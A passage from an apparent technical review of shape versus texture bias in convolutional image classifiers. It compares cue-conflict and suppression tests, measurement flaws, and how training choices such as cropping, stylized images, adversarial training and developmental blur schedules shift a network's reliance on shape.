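The difference between people and networks is very large, and it held up in several checks. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, they still showed a substantial shape bias. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, favoured texture about as much as one trained on ImageNet. The networks' preference for texture was weaker when the researchers cut the textures to the silhouettes of objects and left the background white.

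Geirhos and colleagues attribute the preference to the training images, since a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images mostly followed shape.

### What happens when the background is white

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the formerly white background, while the shape stays where the object was. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that this imbalance favours texture. They tested an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, keeping the scoring procedure but changing the images. In one version they restored the white background around the textured object, and in others they also shrank it.

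The last two columns follow from the shape bias and the share of images that the network labelled by either cue.

| Test images | Shape bias | Labelled by shape | Labelled by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at a quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

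The same network therefore relies more on texture or more on shape depending on what surrounds the object. A white background removes texture and also makes the outline stand out, so both effects may contribute to the jump from 21% to 66%.

Wolff and Wolff offer a geometric explanation for the result with smaller objects. Halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but quarters its area, so texture loses a larger share of its pixels than shape does. But shrinking the object also shrinks the elements of its texture. A network that recognises elephant skin by wrinkles of a certain width may fail when the wrinkles are half as wide, however many pixels they cover.

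Geirhos and colleagues had found that classifiers still preferred texture when tested on filled silhouettes, which also have white backgrounds. Wolff and Wolff attribute the discrepancy to contours inside the object. Style transfer preserves some of these contours, such as the line of a cat's jaw, while a filled silhouette has none.

Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks (ResNet-18) on artificial pictures, where they could control each cue. They used three shapes, three textures and four colours as features. Every class combined two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, and the test images paired features from different classes. The networks relied more on features that covered more pixels, regardless of kind. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the order of influence. Features also had less influence when they varied more within a class, resembled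 features of other classes or were missing from some training images. This is good evidence that CNNs have no fixed bias towards texture in simple pictures, but it doesn't show that pixel counts explain what a network learns from a million photographs.

The score also depends on the method of comparison. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) used triplets, each with an image to be matched, another with the same shape and a third with the same texture. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only 2% on this test, compared with about 20% by Geirhos and colleagues' method. Hermann and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test gave a similarly low figure.

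### Weak cues, missing labels and a misleading ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, examined whether cue-conflict images contain the intended cues. If the shape in these images were intact, the classes that networks recognise best from it should also be the ones they recognise best from silhouettes and edge drawings. The results agreed mainly with those for edge drawings, so style transfer seems to preserve pieces of contour better than overall form. Networks' success with the textures also correlated with their success on the pure shape images, which suggests that the textures also contain shape information, as a texture made of whole bottles clearly does.

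The balance between the cues also varies from image to image. In one, elephant texture obscures the shape of a keyboard, and in another, a pattern of clocks hides a bear. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team repeated the test with its own replacement images.

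| | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict images | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Kim and colleagues' images | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Given the low agreement on texture, people may name the shape of these images partly because they can't tell what the texture is. That would also explain why telling them to ignore shape has so little effect.

Another complaint concerns the sixteen permitted answers. Suppose a network's first choice among its 1,000 labels is "rabbit", followed by "cat" and "dog", and rabbit is not one of the sixteen categories. The scoring then treats "cat" as the answer, although the network's actual label was wrong. Averaged over many ImageNet-trained CNNs, the restriction changes the results a great deal:

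| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 4% | 21% |
| Only the sixteen categories | 20% | 30% |

Restricting the labels makes both cues look more effective than they are. It also makes the preference for texture look weaker, since shape accounts for about 16% of the matching answers when all labels are available and 40% when they are restricted. *The Shape of Events* (2026) still applies the sixteen-category scoring to nine versions of ResNet-34, together with tests that shuffle and rotate patches.

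Shape bias does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8, and one that identifies 80% and 20% gets the same score. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at recognising textures. On Wolff and Wolff's smallest objects, for example, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 87.7% to 89.1% while the share of images it labelled by shape fell from 50% to 38%.

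### Shape and texture in separate images

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, separates the two cues. It has 300 images in each of twenty classes derived from ImageNet. People recognise ten of the classes mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Images in the shape classes keep only the shape, and images in the texture classes keep only the texture.

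The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of labels:

shape sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/*r*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the rank of the correct label for image *i*, and *N* is the number of images. If the correct label ranks first, second and fourth for three images, shape sensitivity is (1 + ½ + ¼) / 3, or about 0.58. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. The separate sensitivities distinguish a network that is poor at both cues from one that is good at both, even if their shape preferences are the same.

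On this test, a ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, nearly even, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. Averaged across all the ImageNet-trained CNNs, the first choice was correct for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images.

Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately also clarifies some odd results. Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several ResNets with less and less precision, from 32 bits per number down to 2. As precision fell, shape preference on the conflict images increased, even though sensitivity to both shape and texture declined on the new images. Adversarial training raised the shape preference of ResNet-50s on the conflict images but had no significant effect on shape preference in the new test. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

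The even score for ResNet-50 needs some caution because shape and texture are tested on different classes. If clocks are harder to identify from their shape than strawberries are from their surface, the network will seem biased towards texture, and another choice of twenty classes could reverse the result. Kim and colleagues also judge the test partly by whether it matches their expectations about the effects of different kinds of training, which is weak support when those expectations are in doubt. And since no image contains competing cues, the score measures how well the network recognises each cue alone and doesn't show which it would follow if they conflicted.

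### Removing one kind of information from photographs

When cues conflict, a network can follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the network would do nearly as well without it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore measured reliance, which they define as the loss of accuracy when one kind of information is mostly removed. They share the objections to leaking cues and to texture in the background. They also object that Geirhos and colleagues' participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

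Their suppression test uses 800 photographs, fifty for each of sixteen categories. They altered each photograph in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut it into a 3×3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, and shuffled the squares.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6×6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it and gives more weight to those of similar colour. Fine detail fades, while strong edges mostly survive.
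- **Colour:** they converted it to grey.

Twenty people classified the photographs after seeing each one for a fifth of a second, this time by clicking on words. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
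| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when most of the texture was removed, but only 28% after the finer shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like a preference for texture in the conflict experiment.

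Modern training raised the share of its accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the finer shuffling from 28% to 62%, without any change to the architecture. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, however, still lost more than three quarters of their accuracy. Burgert and colleagues suggest that longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and stronger penalties against overfitting encourage a network to use more kinds of evidence, but they acknowledge that some of those alterations, such as blanking out squares, resemble the shuffling in the test.

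The scoring exaggerates the gap between people and networks. A network was marked correct only if it gave the correct category a probability above 0.5, while a person's best guess counted however unsure the person was. If each network's best guess is counted instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% after the finer shuffling and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, about as much as people. The order of the four conditions stayed the same for ResNet-50.

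That order also holds for most kinds of object. For 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, recognition suffered more from the loss of local shape than from the loss of texture. The exceptions included corn, spider's webs, stone walls and zebras, which are close to what most people would call textures. Zebras were also among the classes least affected by rearrangement in Farahat and colleagues' study.

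ResNet-50 classifies images well when 75-pixel pieces are moved but badly when 37-pixel pieces are, so it seems to need structure that fits in the larger squares but not the smaller ones. This agrees with Farahat and colleagues' finding that networks learn arrangements up to an intermediate size. However, some of the loss may come from false edges, because the finer grid makes ten cuts across the image instead of four.

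How much a network relies on shape, texture or colour also varies with the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. Compared with networks for everyday objects, the medical networks relied more on colour and those for aerial photographs more on texture. Many of the classes in aerial photographs, such as fields and residential areas, are repeating patterns.

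### Comparing blur with distortion

A larger drop in accuracy can mean that the network relies more on the missing information, or that the researchers removed more of it. Burgert and colleagues' checks suggest that their alterations differ in strength. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture in the photographs, according to two measures of fine detail, and the 6×6 shuffling left 18% of the shape, according to two measures of edges. These percentages aren't comparable because they describe different properties, but they give no reason to think the two alterations do equal damage.

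Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the suppression of texture and of shape on one scale. They suppressed texture by blurring the photographs, and shape by grid distortion, which stretches and squeezes an image as if it were printed on rubber. They avoided shuffling because it creates false edges and mixes the object with its background.

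Their scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), estimates how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the categories apart. They calculated it in four steps:

1. Divide each of 800 clean photographs into regions at three scales (the whole image, quarters and sixteenths), and use wavelet filters to measure how much detail of each size and orientation each region contains.
2. Find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the sixteen categories. This gives each photograph a position **z** in a space with at most fifteen dimensions.
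3. Measure the separation *J*, which is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them.
4. Put the altered photographs through the same measurements and combinations, and measure *J* again.

The two spreads are sums of squared distances. If **μ**ₖ is the average position of the *n*ₖ photographs in category *k*, and **μ** is the average of all the photographs, then

*J* = Σₖ *n*ₖ ‖**μ**ₖ − **μ**‖² / Σₖ Σᵢ ‖**z**ᵢ − **μ**ₖ‖²

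where the inner sum in the denominator covers the photographs in category *k*. The index is

SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(clean)

If an alteration reduces *J* from 2 to 1.5, for example, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues applied blur and distortion at many strengths and compared the networks' accuracy where the two had similar SDI values. All five CNNs lost more accuracy with blur than with distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

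Matching the damage is an improvement, but replacing shuffling with distortion probably explains more of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues. At one representative setting of each alteration, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with distortion. Three of the other four CNNs also did worse with blur. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet.

Distortion is gentler than shuffling the squares of a grid in that it keeps an object's parts in the same arrangement. It bends a teapot's spout, but the spout stays attached to the body, opposite the handle. Networks tolerate distortion better than shuffling, as might be expected from Cadena and colleagues' earlier finding that many units tolerate small deformations.

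The index also depends on the handcrafted wavelet measurements. It treats blur and distortion as equally damaging if they do equal harm to a classifier based on those measurements, but a CNN or a person may use quite different information. Warping a dog's head moves detail from one region to another, which changes the measurements even if the head is still easy to recognise. The index would then overstate the damage and make the network seem to rely little on shape.

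Another problem is that Jiang and colleagues chose the combinations of measurements using the same 800 clean photographs on which they measured *J*(clean). With up to 512 dimensions to choose from before the last step, the categories will look better separated in these photographs than they would in new ones. Part of any drop in *J* may therefore occur because an altered photograph no longer matches the one used to build the scale. Other ways of measuring separation gave broadly similar trends, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the features and alterations they chose. A comparison at settings that people find equally difficult would avoid the dependence on wavelets.

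Jiang and colleagues also found that vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than CNNs under both blur and distortion. At the representative settings, the transformers kept an average of 84% in each case, while the CNNs kept 68% with blur and 72% with distortion. The transformers' features also lost less of their ability to predict activity in the human visual cortex.

### Squares, circles and the role of architecture

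Burgert and colleagues' result for modern training suggests that the cues a CNN relies on are not fixed. In contrast, Kayyam (2026) argues in the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* that a preference for texture is built into convolutional networks and that more data won't remove it.

Kayyam's experiment is deliberately simple. In the training images, every square contains a grating and every circle contains dots, so either cue is enough to classify them perfectly. The images are 28 pixels wide, and the objects vary in size and position. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 images and then tested them in four conditions:

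| Test images | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues, as in training | square with a grating | nearly perfect |
| Conflicting cues | square with dots | labels follow the texture |
| Texture only | dots across the whole image | better than shape only |
| Shape only | square without its texture | worse than texture only |

Keeping the texture inside the object removes the imbalance in the background. Conflict and removal tests both favour texture here, so Kayyam argues that the apparent contradiction in the literature comes from flawed images. On this view, suppression studies that find a reliance on shape leave behind some of the information they were meant to remove. In the paper's abstract, titled *Position*, Kayyam adds that evidence for shape often reflects sensitivity to local fragments rather than to the overall form. This is compatible with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion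 that CNNs rely on local shape.

Kayyam attributes CNNs' reliance on texture to their small filters, which make local patterns available before any large structure, and to pooling, which discards exact positions. Kayyam argues that altering the training images may change a network's answers but leaves this mechanism in place. To show that architecture matters, Kayyam tested a CNN that allows only sparse activity. With the same data and training, it followed shape more often than the ordinary CNN. The advantage disappeared on two other sets of images, textured handwritten digits and textured clothing, and Kayyam presents the result as a proof of principle rather than a solution.

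Texture alone also worked better than shape alone for the experiment's vision transformer and for its multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions. Convolution is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of this result. Something in the task itself may favour texture.

In Wolff and Wolff's artificial images, which gave shapes and textures similar numbers of pixels, CNNs had no strong preference for either. This suggests that the grating and the dots may have an advantage here partly because they cover far more of the image than the outline does. A square 14 pixels wide has an area of 196 pixels but only 52 pixels along its edge. The texture-only test adds to the advantage by filling the whole image with the pattern. The grating and the dots also stay the same kind of pattern in every image, while the outline changes size.

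Other critics say that the best cue depends on the task. Kayyam agrees, and argues for a balance between cues rather than for shape alone. Still others describe the preference for texture as a shortcut, an easy cue that happens to work on the training data. Kayyam accepts that networks favour features that are easy to extract, but replies that this is what we should expect from their architecture and training. This reply attributes the preference partly to training, which weakens the claim that architecture is the root of the problem.

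The evidence better supports a narrower version of Kayyam's claim, that convolution may make global shape harder to learn. CNNs learn local patterns more readily than large arrangements in many tasks, and ResNet-50 did poorly on the object-anagram test. But the evidence doesn't show that convolution makes learning global shape impossible. Farahat and colleagues' networks learned to use the arrangement of distant features in sketches, and Hermann and colleagues' networks learned to classify conflict images by shape.

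### Preference, reliance and available information

Many of these results are compatible because they measure different things. A conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue decides the label when shape and texture disagree. A suppression test measures reliance, meaning how much a network depends on a cue to classify ordinary photographs. A probe measures what information is available in a layer.

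In a simple network that adds up points of evidence, all three can differ. Suppose a cat's shape adds 4 points to "cat" and its fur adds 3, while an unrelated class always gets 3.5 points from the rest of the picture. In a conflict image, elephant skin covers both the cat and the background, so it adds 6 points to "elephant".

| Picture | Cat | Elephant | Unrelated class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
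| Ordinary photograph | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 | 3.5 | cat |
| Fur removed | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | cat |
| Shape removed | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | unrelated class |
| Cat shape, elephant skin everywhere | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | elephant |

This network relies more on shape than on texture, because it makes a mistake only when the shape is removed. But it follows texture in the conflict image. A probe could read both cues from it, as Hermann and colleagues' probes did with ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues could therefore be right about which cue a network prefers, and Burgert and colleagues could be right about which cue the same network relies on.

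Burgert and colleagues' dispute with Jiang and colleagues is different, because both groups measure reliance. Their measurements can still all be correct. ResNet-50 may rely on the structure that shuffling 37-pixel squares destroys, still classify well when that structure is smoothly distorted, and also rely on much of the detail that blur removes. But neither group can conclude that CNNs in general rely more on shape or more on texture without saying how the researchers removed the shape or texture. Distinguishing preference from reliance can't settle the dispute over architecture either, since Kayyam claims that architecture causes the preference itself.

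### What blur leaves of a giraffe's coat

The suppression tests also treat texture mostly as fine detail. That works for fur, but not for the patches of a giraffe's coat in close-up. Blurring an image reduces the contrast of a regular pattern by an amount that depends on its period *P*, the distance over which it repeats:

share of contrast that remains = exp(−2π²σ² / *P*²)

where σ is the width of the blur. At Jiang and colleagues' representative setting, σ is 2 pixels. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep about 29% of their contrast, while a pattern that repeats every 56 pixels, a quarter of the image's width, keeps about 98%. The giraffe loses its hairs but keeps its patches. A network that recognises the animal by those patches could do well on the blurred photograph, and the test would count this as evidence that it doesn't need texture. The bilateral filter has the same limitation,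 because it averages over a region only about 12 pixels wide.

Researchers check these alterations with two measures, but neither can reveal the problem, because both rely on the same definition of texture as the alterations. One is the variance of brightness inside windows 11 pixels wide, which is close to zero in the middle of a large patch. The other is the share of an image's energy at high frequencies, which Burgert and colleagues define as more than 11 cycles across the image. Anything that repeats over more than about 20 pixels falls below that limit. The layout of a giraffe's patches therefore hardly affects either measure, although their sharp borders contribute to both.

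Shuffling has the opposite effect. The finer grid's 37-pixel squares are smaller than the coat's 56-pixel patches, so shuffling cuts the patches apart and joins pieces that don't match. By the two measures of fine detail, the texture is still completely intact, so any loss of accuracy counts as reliance on shape. Part of the "local shape" on which ResNet-50 depends could therefore be large-scale texture. A fairer test would move whole patches without cutting them, which should leave the coat recognisable to a network that represents it as a texture.

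The newer conflict tests don't fill this gap. Kim and colleagues require a texture to remain recognisable in small pieces of different sizes, which favours fine patterns such as honeycomb and excludes animal coats with patches large enough to fill a piece. Kayyam's dots and gratings have to repeat inside objects smaller than 28 pixels. Geirhos and colleagues' original textures include some large elements, such as the rows of bottles, but the shape-bias score averages the results for these with the results for close-ups of skin and fur.

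## What changes when the training changes

Kayyam argues that a preference for texture is built into convolutional networks. If so, it should survive most changes in how a network learns. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Their shape bias ranged from 13% to 81%, compared with 21% for the original training method.

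### Photographs repainted at random

The ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 81% was trained on Stylized ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues created to test whether the training images cause a network's preference for texture or shape. They repainted every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, but brushstrokes replace its fur. The same brushstrokes are just as likely to appear on a teapot, so texture no longer predicts the class. They made the cue-conflict test images with a different style-transfer method, so the network couldn't do well on the test just by getting used to one method.

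BagNets provide a check that the repainting removes useful local patterns. The table shows how often the correct label was among the top five.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

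Small patches are nearly enough to classify ImageNet photographs, but not the repainted versions. ResNet-50 can evidently learn larger structure when the training images require it, and what it learns also works on ordinary photographs. The network trained on repainted images had the correct label in its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the network trained on photographs did so for only 16.4% of repainted ones.

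After training on repainted images alone, the network's first choice was correct for 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet images, down from 76.1%. Geirhos and colleagues recovered the loss by training on both collections and finishing on photographs, which gave 76.7%. That small gain can't be credited to a preference for shape, because finishing on photographs may remove the preference. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, report that a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet returned to a texture bias of 79.7%.

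### Learning from conflicting images

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is inherently harder than texture for CNNs to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, using either the shapes or the textures as labels, and varied the number of training images. If convolution biased the networks towards texture, they should have needed fewer images or less time to learn the texture labels than the shape labels.

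The fairest comparison uses Navon's large letters made of small letters, because the same 26 letters serve as both shapes and textures. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer images and less training. Results on the cue-conflict images also showed no evidence of an obstacle to learning shape, but it is unknown how much of each cue remains in those images.

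A BagNet with 17-pixel patches learned texture more easily than shape in both collections. An architecture can therefore cause a preference for texture if its receptive field is too small to cover the shapes, but AlexNet and ResNet-50 don't have that limitation.

### Why tight crops favour texture

Standard ImageNet training rarely uses whole photographs. It cuts a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each image's area and stretches it to 224×224 pixels. Tight crops of the same cat photograph may contain an ear and part of the back in one round of training and two legs in the next, so the outline is an unreliable clue, while almost any crop of the cat contains fur.

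When Hermann and colleagues replaced random crops with a fixed central crop, shape bias rose in all four networks they tested, including from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7% because its training images were less varied, but the share of conflict images it labelled by shape rose from 11.7% to 16.3%. Shape bias also rose step by step as the minimum area of the random crops increased.

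Cropping should affect large-scale textures too, although these experiments didn't measure this. A square crop with 8% of the photograph's area is 28% as wide as the photograph. If each patch of a giraffe's coat is a quarter of the photograph's width, the crop contains little more than one patch, enlarged three and a half times. The crop shows the patch's border and colours but not how the patches fit together. Tight crops may therefore favour small patterns over large textures as well as large shapes.

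### Colour, blur and noise

Most ImageNet photographs are well lit and sharp. Hermann and colleagues suspected that more varied viewing conditions would make networks rely more on shape, so they tried colour distortion, blur and noise, applying each to a random half of the training images. Noise had the largest effect of any single alteration, raising ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%. Rotating images by quarter turns or blanking out squares had almost no effect.

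The effects add up. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Shape bias | Labelled by shape | Labelled by texture | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
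| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations to 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The final network labels more than three times as many images by shape as the standard one, so its shape bias isn't higher just because it fails to recognise textures. But the last two steps add 13.5 points to shape bias without improving accuracy on sketches, where only shape can help. Most of the improvement on sketches comes from colour distortion, which raises shape bias by only six points.

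Blur and noise make fine detail unreliable, but Gavrikov and Keuper found that a network with a high shape bias can still rely on it. When they filtered out fine detail at several strengths, the standard ResNet-50 kept 63% of its accuracy on average, while the more shape-biased one trained on Stylized ImageNet kept only 56%.

### Other objectives and other architectures

ImageNet's labels may lead networks to rely on texture, because telling apart dozens of similarly shaped dog breeds requires attention to their coats. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on tasks that don't need the labels, froze the convolutional layers and fitted new final layers on ImageNet.

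| Task used to train ResNet-50's convolutional layers | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Match altered copies of a picture (Exemplar) | 14.4% |
| Name the object | 21.9% |
| Generate images and encode them (BigBiGAN) | 31.9% |
| Tell which way up the picture is | 32.3% |
| Match altered copies, with stronger alterations (SimCLR) | 37.0% |
| Name the object, with SimCLR's alterations | 40.4% |

Training a network to predict rotation probably helps because fur looks much the same upside down, so the network can't use it to tell which way up a picture is. SimCLR's good result seems to come mostly from its image augmentations, since ordinary training on labels did slightly better with the same augmentations.

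Replacing convolution with attention made even less difference. A ResNet-50 that used attention had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. However, each position could attend only to a 7×7 neighbourhood, so this experiment tests the effect of convolution itself, not the effect of restricting the network to nearby information.

More accurate networks had a higher shape bias across the sixteen architectures that Hermann and colleagues trained in the same way, but a lower one across Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 ResNet-50s, which were trained in different ways. Perhaps a better architecture extracts more of every kind of feature, including shape, while a training method that suits ImageNet makes fuller use of whatever predicts its labels. More data doesn't necessarily raise shape bias either. A ResNet-50 trained without labels on a separate collection of 100 million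 images had the same shape bias as the standard one, 21%.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average over the training images of

max_Δ *L*(θ, *x* + Δ, *y*)

where *L* is the error on image *x* with correct label *y*, and the maximum is over every change Δ below a fixed size, so the network learns from the most damaging one. The method is meant to protect classifiers from deliberate attacks, but it also makes them follow shape. Chen and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of three architectures:

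| | Shape bias, standard | Shape bias, adversarial | ImageNet accuracy, standard | ImageNet accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% | 56.5% | 39.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% | 69.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 57.9% |

Adversarial training increased shape choices on conflict images even more than methods designed to favour shape did. It is uncertain how much of this increase reflects a real preference for shape, since Kim and colleagues found no significant effect in their own test. However, Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 recognised 22% of silhouettes, compared with 4% for the standard one. It also lost more accuracy than the standard one when they cut photographs into squares and shuffled the squares.

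In AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the variation between neighbouring weights within a filter fell by about 40% on average. Smooth filters average out pixel-sized noise before it reaches later layers. But this variation rose slightly in ResNet-50, whose shape bias increased the most, so smoother filters can't be the general explanation for the increase in shape bias.

An adversarially trained GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet both rely more on shape than their standard versions, yet they appear to contain more texture detectors. By Network Dissection's labels, the GoogLeNet had 34% more texture detectors than the standard one and twice as many colour detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. The ResNet-50 changed in the same direction.

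This is partly because Network Dissection has no category for a single line or a silhouette, so it may label a channel that responds to curves as a "texture". One AlexNet channel labelled "spiralled" responds to car wheels and clocks. When Chen and colleagues set this channel to zero, the network changed its answer on 18 conflict images it had classified by shape and 22 it had classified by texture.

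They repeated this for every channel. In the standard AlexNet, removing a texture-labelled channel changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers on average. In the adversarially trained version the numbers were about equal, and Chen and colleagues conclude that its channels are generalists. But the standard AlexNet gave nearly three times as many texture answers as shape answers to begin with, so removing a texture-labelled channel changed at least as large a share of its shape answers as of its texture answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the same channels support both kinds of answer, even before adversarial training.

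### Keeping only the strongest activations

*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) changed the activations instead of the images. Its top-k operation keeps the strongest responses in each channel and sets the rest to zero. Keeping the top 10% in a 14×14 map, for example, leaves about 20 of the 196 positions. A channel that responds to an eye at four positions loses nothing, while a channel that responds to grass at 150 positions loses most of its activity. This difference may be why the operation favours shape.

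Li and colleagues added the operation to an already trained AlexNet and VGG-16. With no further training, shape bias rose to about the level of the best vision transformers in their comparison. They also trained ResNet-18 with the operation in one layer, on two sets of ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy on repainted test images rose from 49.3% to 55.4% for one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% for the other, and accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The gain may not carry over to the full ImageNet, because ten classes with distinctive shapes are much easier to classify.

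When the strong responses were removed from VGG-16's Gram matrices before synthesising textures, the resulting images lost much of their structure and kept mostly texture and colour. A single channel may therefore contribute to shape where it responds strongly and to texture where it responds weakly, but the evidence for this consists of example images.

### Starting with poor eyesight

The largest recent change in shape bias comes from a training schedule based on human development. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, showed ResNet-50 blurred, greyish, low-contrast images at first and gradually improved them, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories, their settings traded accuracy against shape bias:

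| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34% | 63.0% |
| Setting that favours accuracy | 70% | 65.0% |
| Balanced setting | 83% | 4.3 points below standard |

A third setting reached 90%, within the range for people. The first developmental setting shows that shape bias can rise sharply without reducing accuracy. Lu and colleagues chose the settings on a smaller set of images and applied them unchanged to ecoset and ImageNet, so the results don't depend on tuning for each collection.

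Of the three schedules, contrast had the largest effect on shape bias, which reached 73% with contrast alone, 41% with blur alone and 85% with all three together. The contrast step splits each image into waves of different widths and discards the weak ones, whatever their width. Strong, broad waves carry much of an object's overall form, which is consistent with the effect on shape bias. They would also carry the bold patches of a giraffe's coat, so this training might preserve large-scale textures too.

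The order of the images also mattered, because showing the same mixture of image qualities in random order produced fewer shape answers. Lu and colleagues then tested the networks on scenes whose contents form a hidden shape, such as buildings and trees arranged into the outline of an animal. The standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of these images, one trained on repainted images in 14.3%, and their most shape-biased network in 36.2%. Training on repainted images had raised shape bias without much improving recognition of these hidden shapes, and it had hardly improved the use of arrangement in Doshi and colleagues' test.

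### The feature that is easiest to extract

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) proposes that when several features predict the label, a network relies more on the one that is easiest to extract. This could explain why a network learns texture from ImageNet even though it can learn shape. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on artificial images with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, using sets where two of the three features predicted the label equally well.

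Linear probes showed that the networks mainly represented one of the two features, favouring colour over shape and shape over texture. Colour was also the easiest to read from an untrained network with random weights, followed by shape and then texture. Training sometimes made the neglected feature harder to read, even though that feature predicted every label.

An easy feature can even displace a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network without convolutions on two features, one that a single weighted sum could extract and a harder one that depended on a combination of inputs. The harder feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when it was correct only 80% of the time. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a 2024 follow-up, used similar pictures and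 added tasks that depend on the features of two objects.

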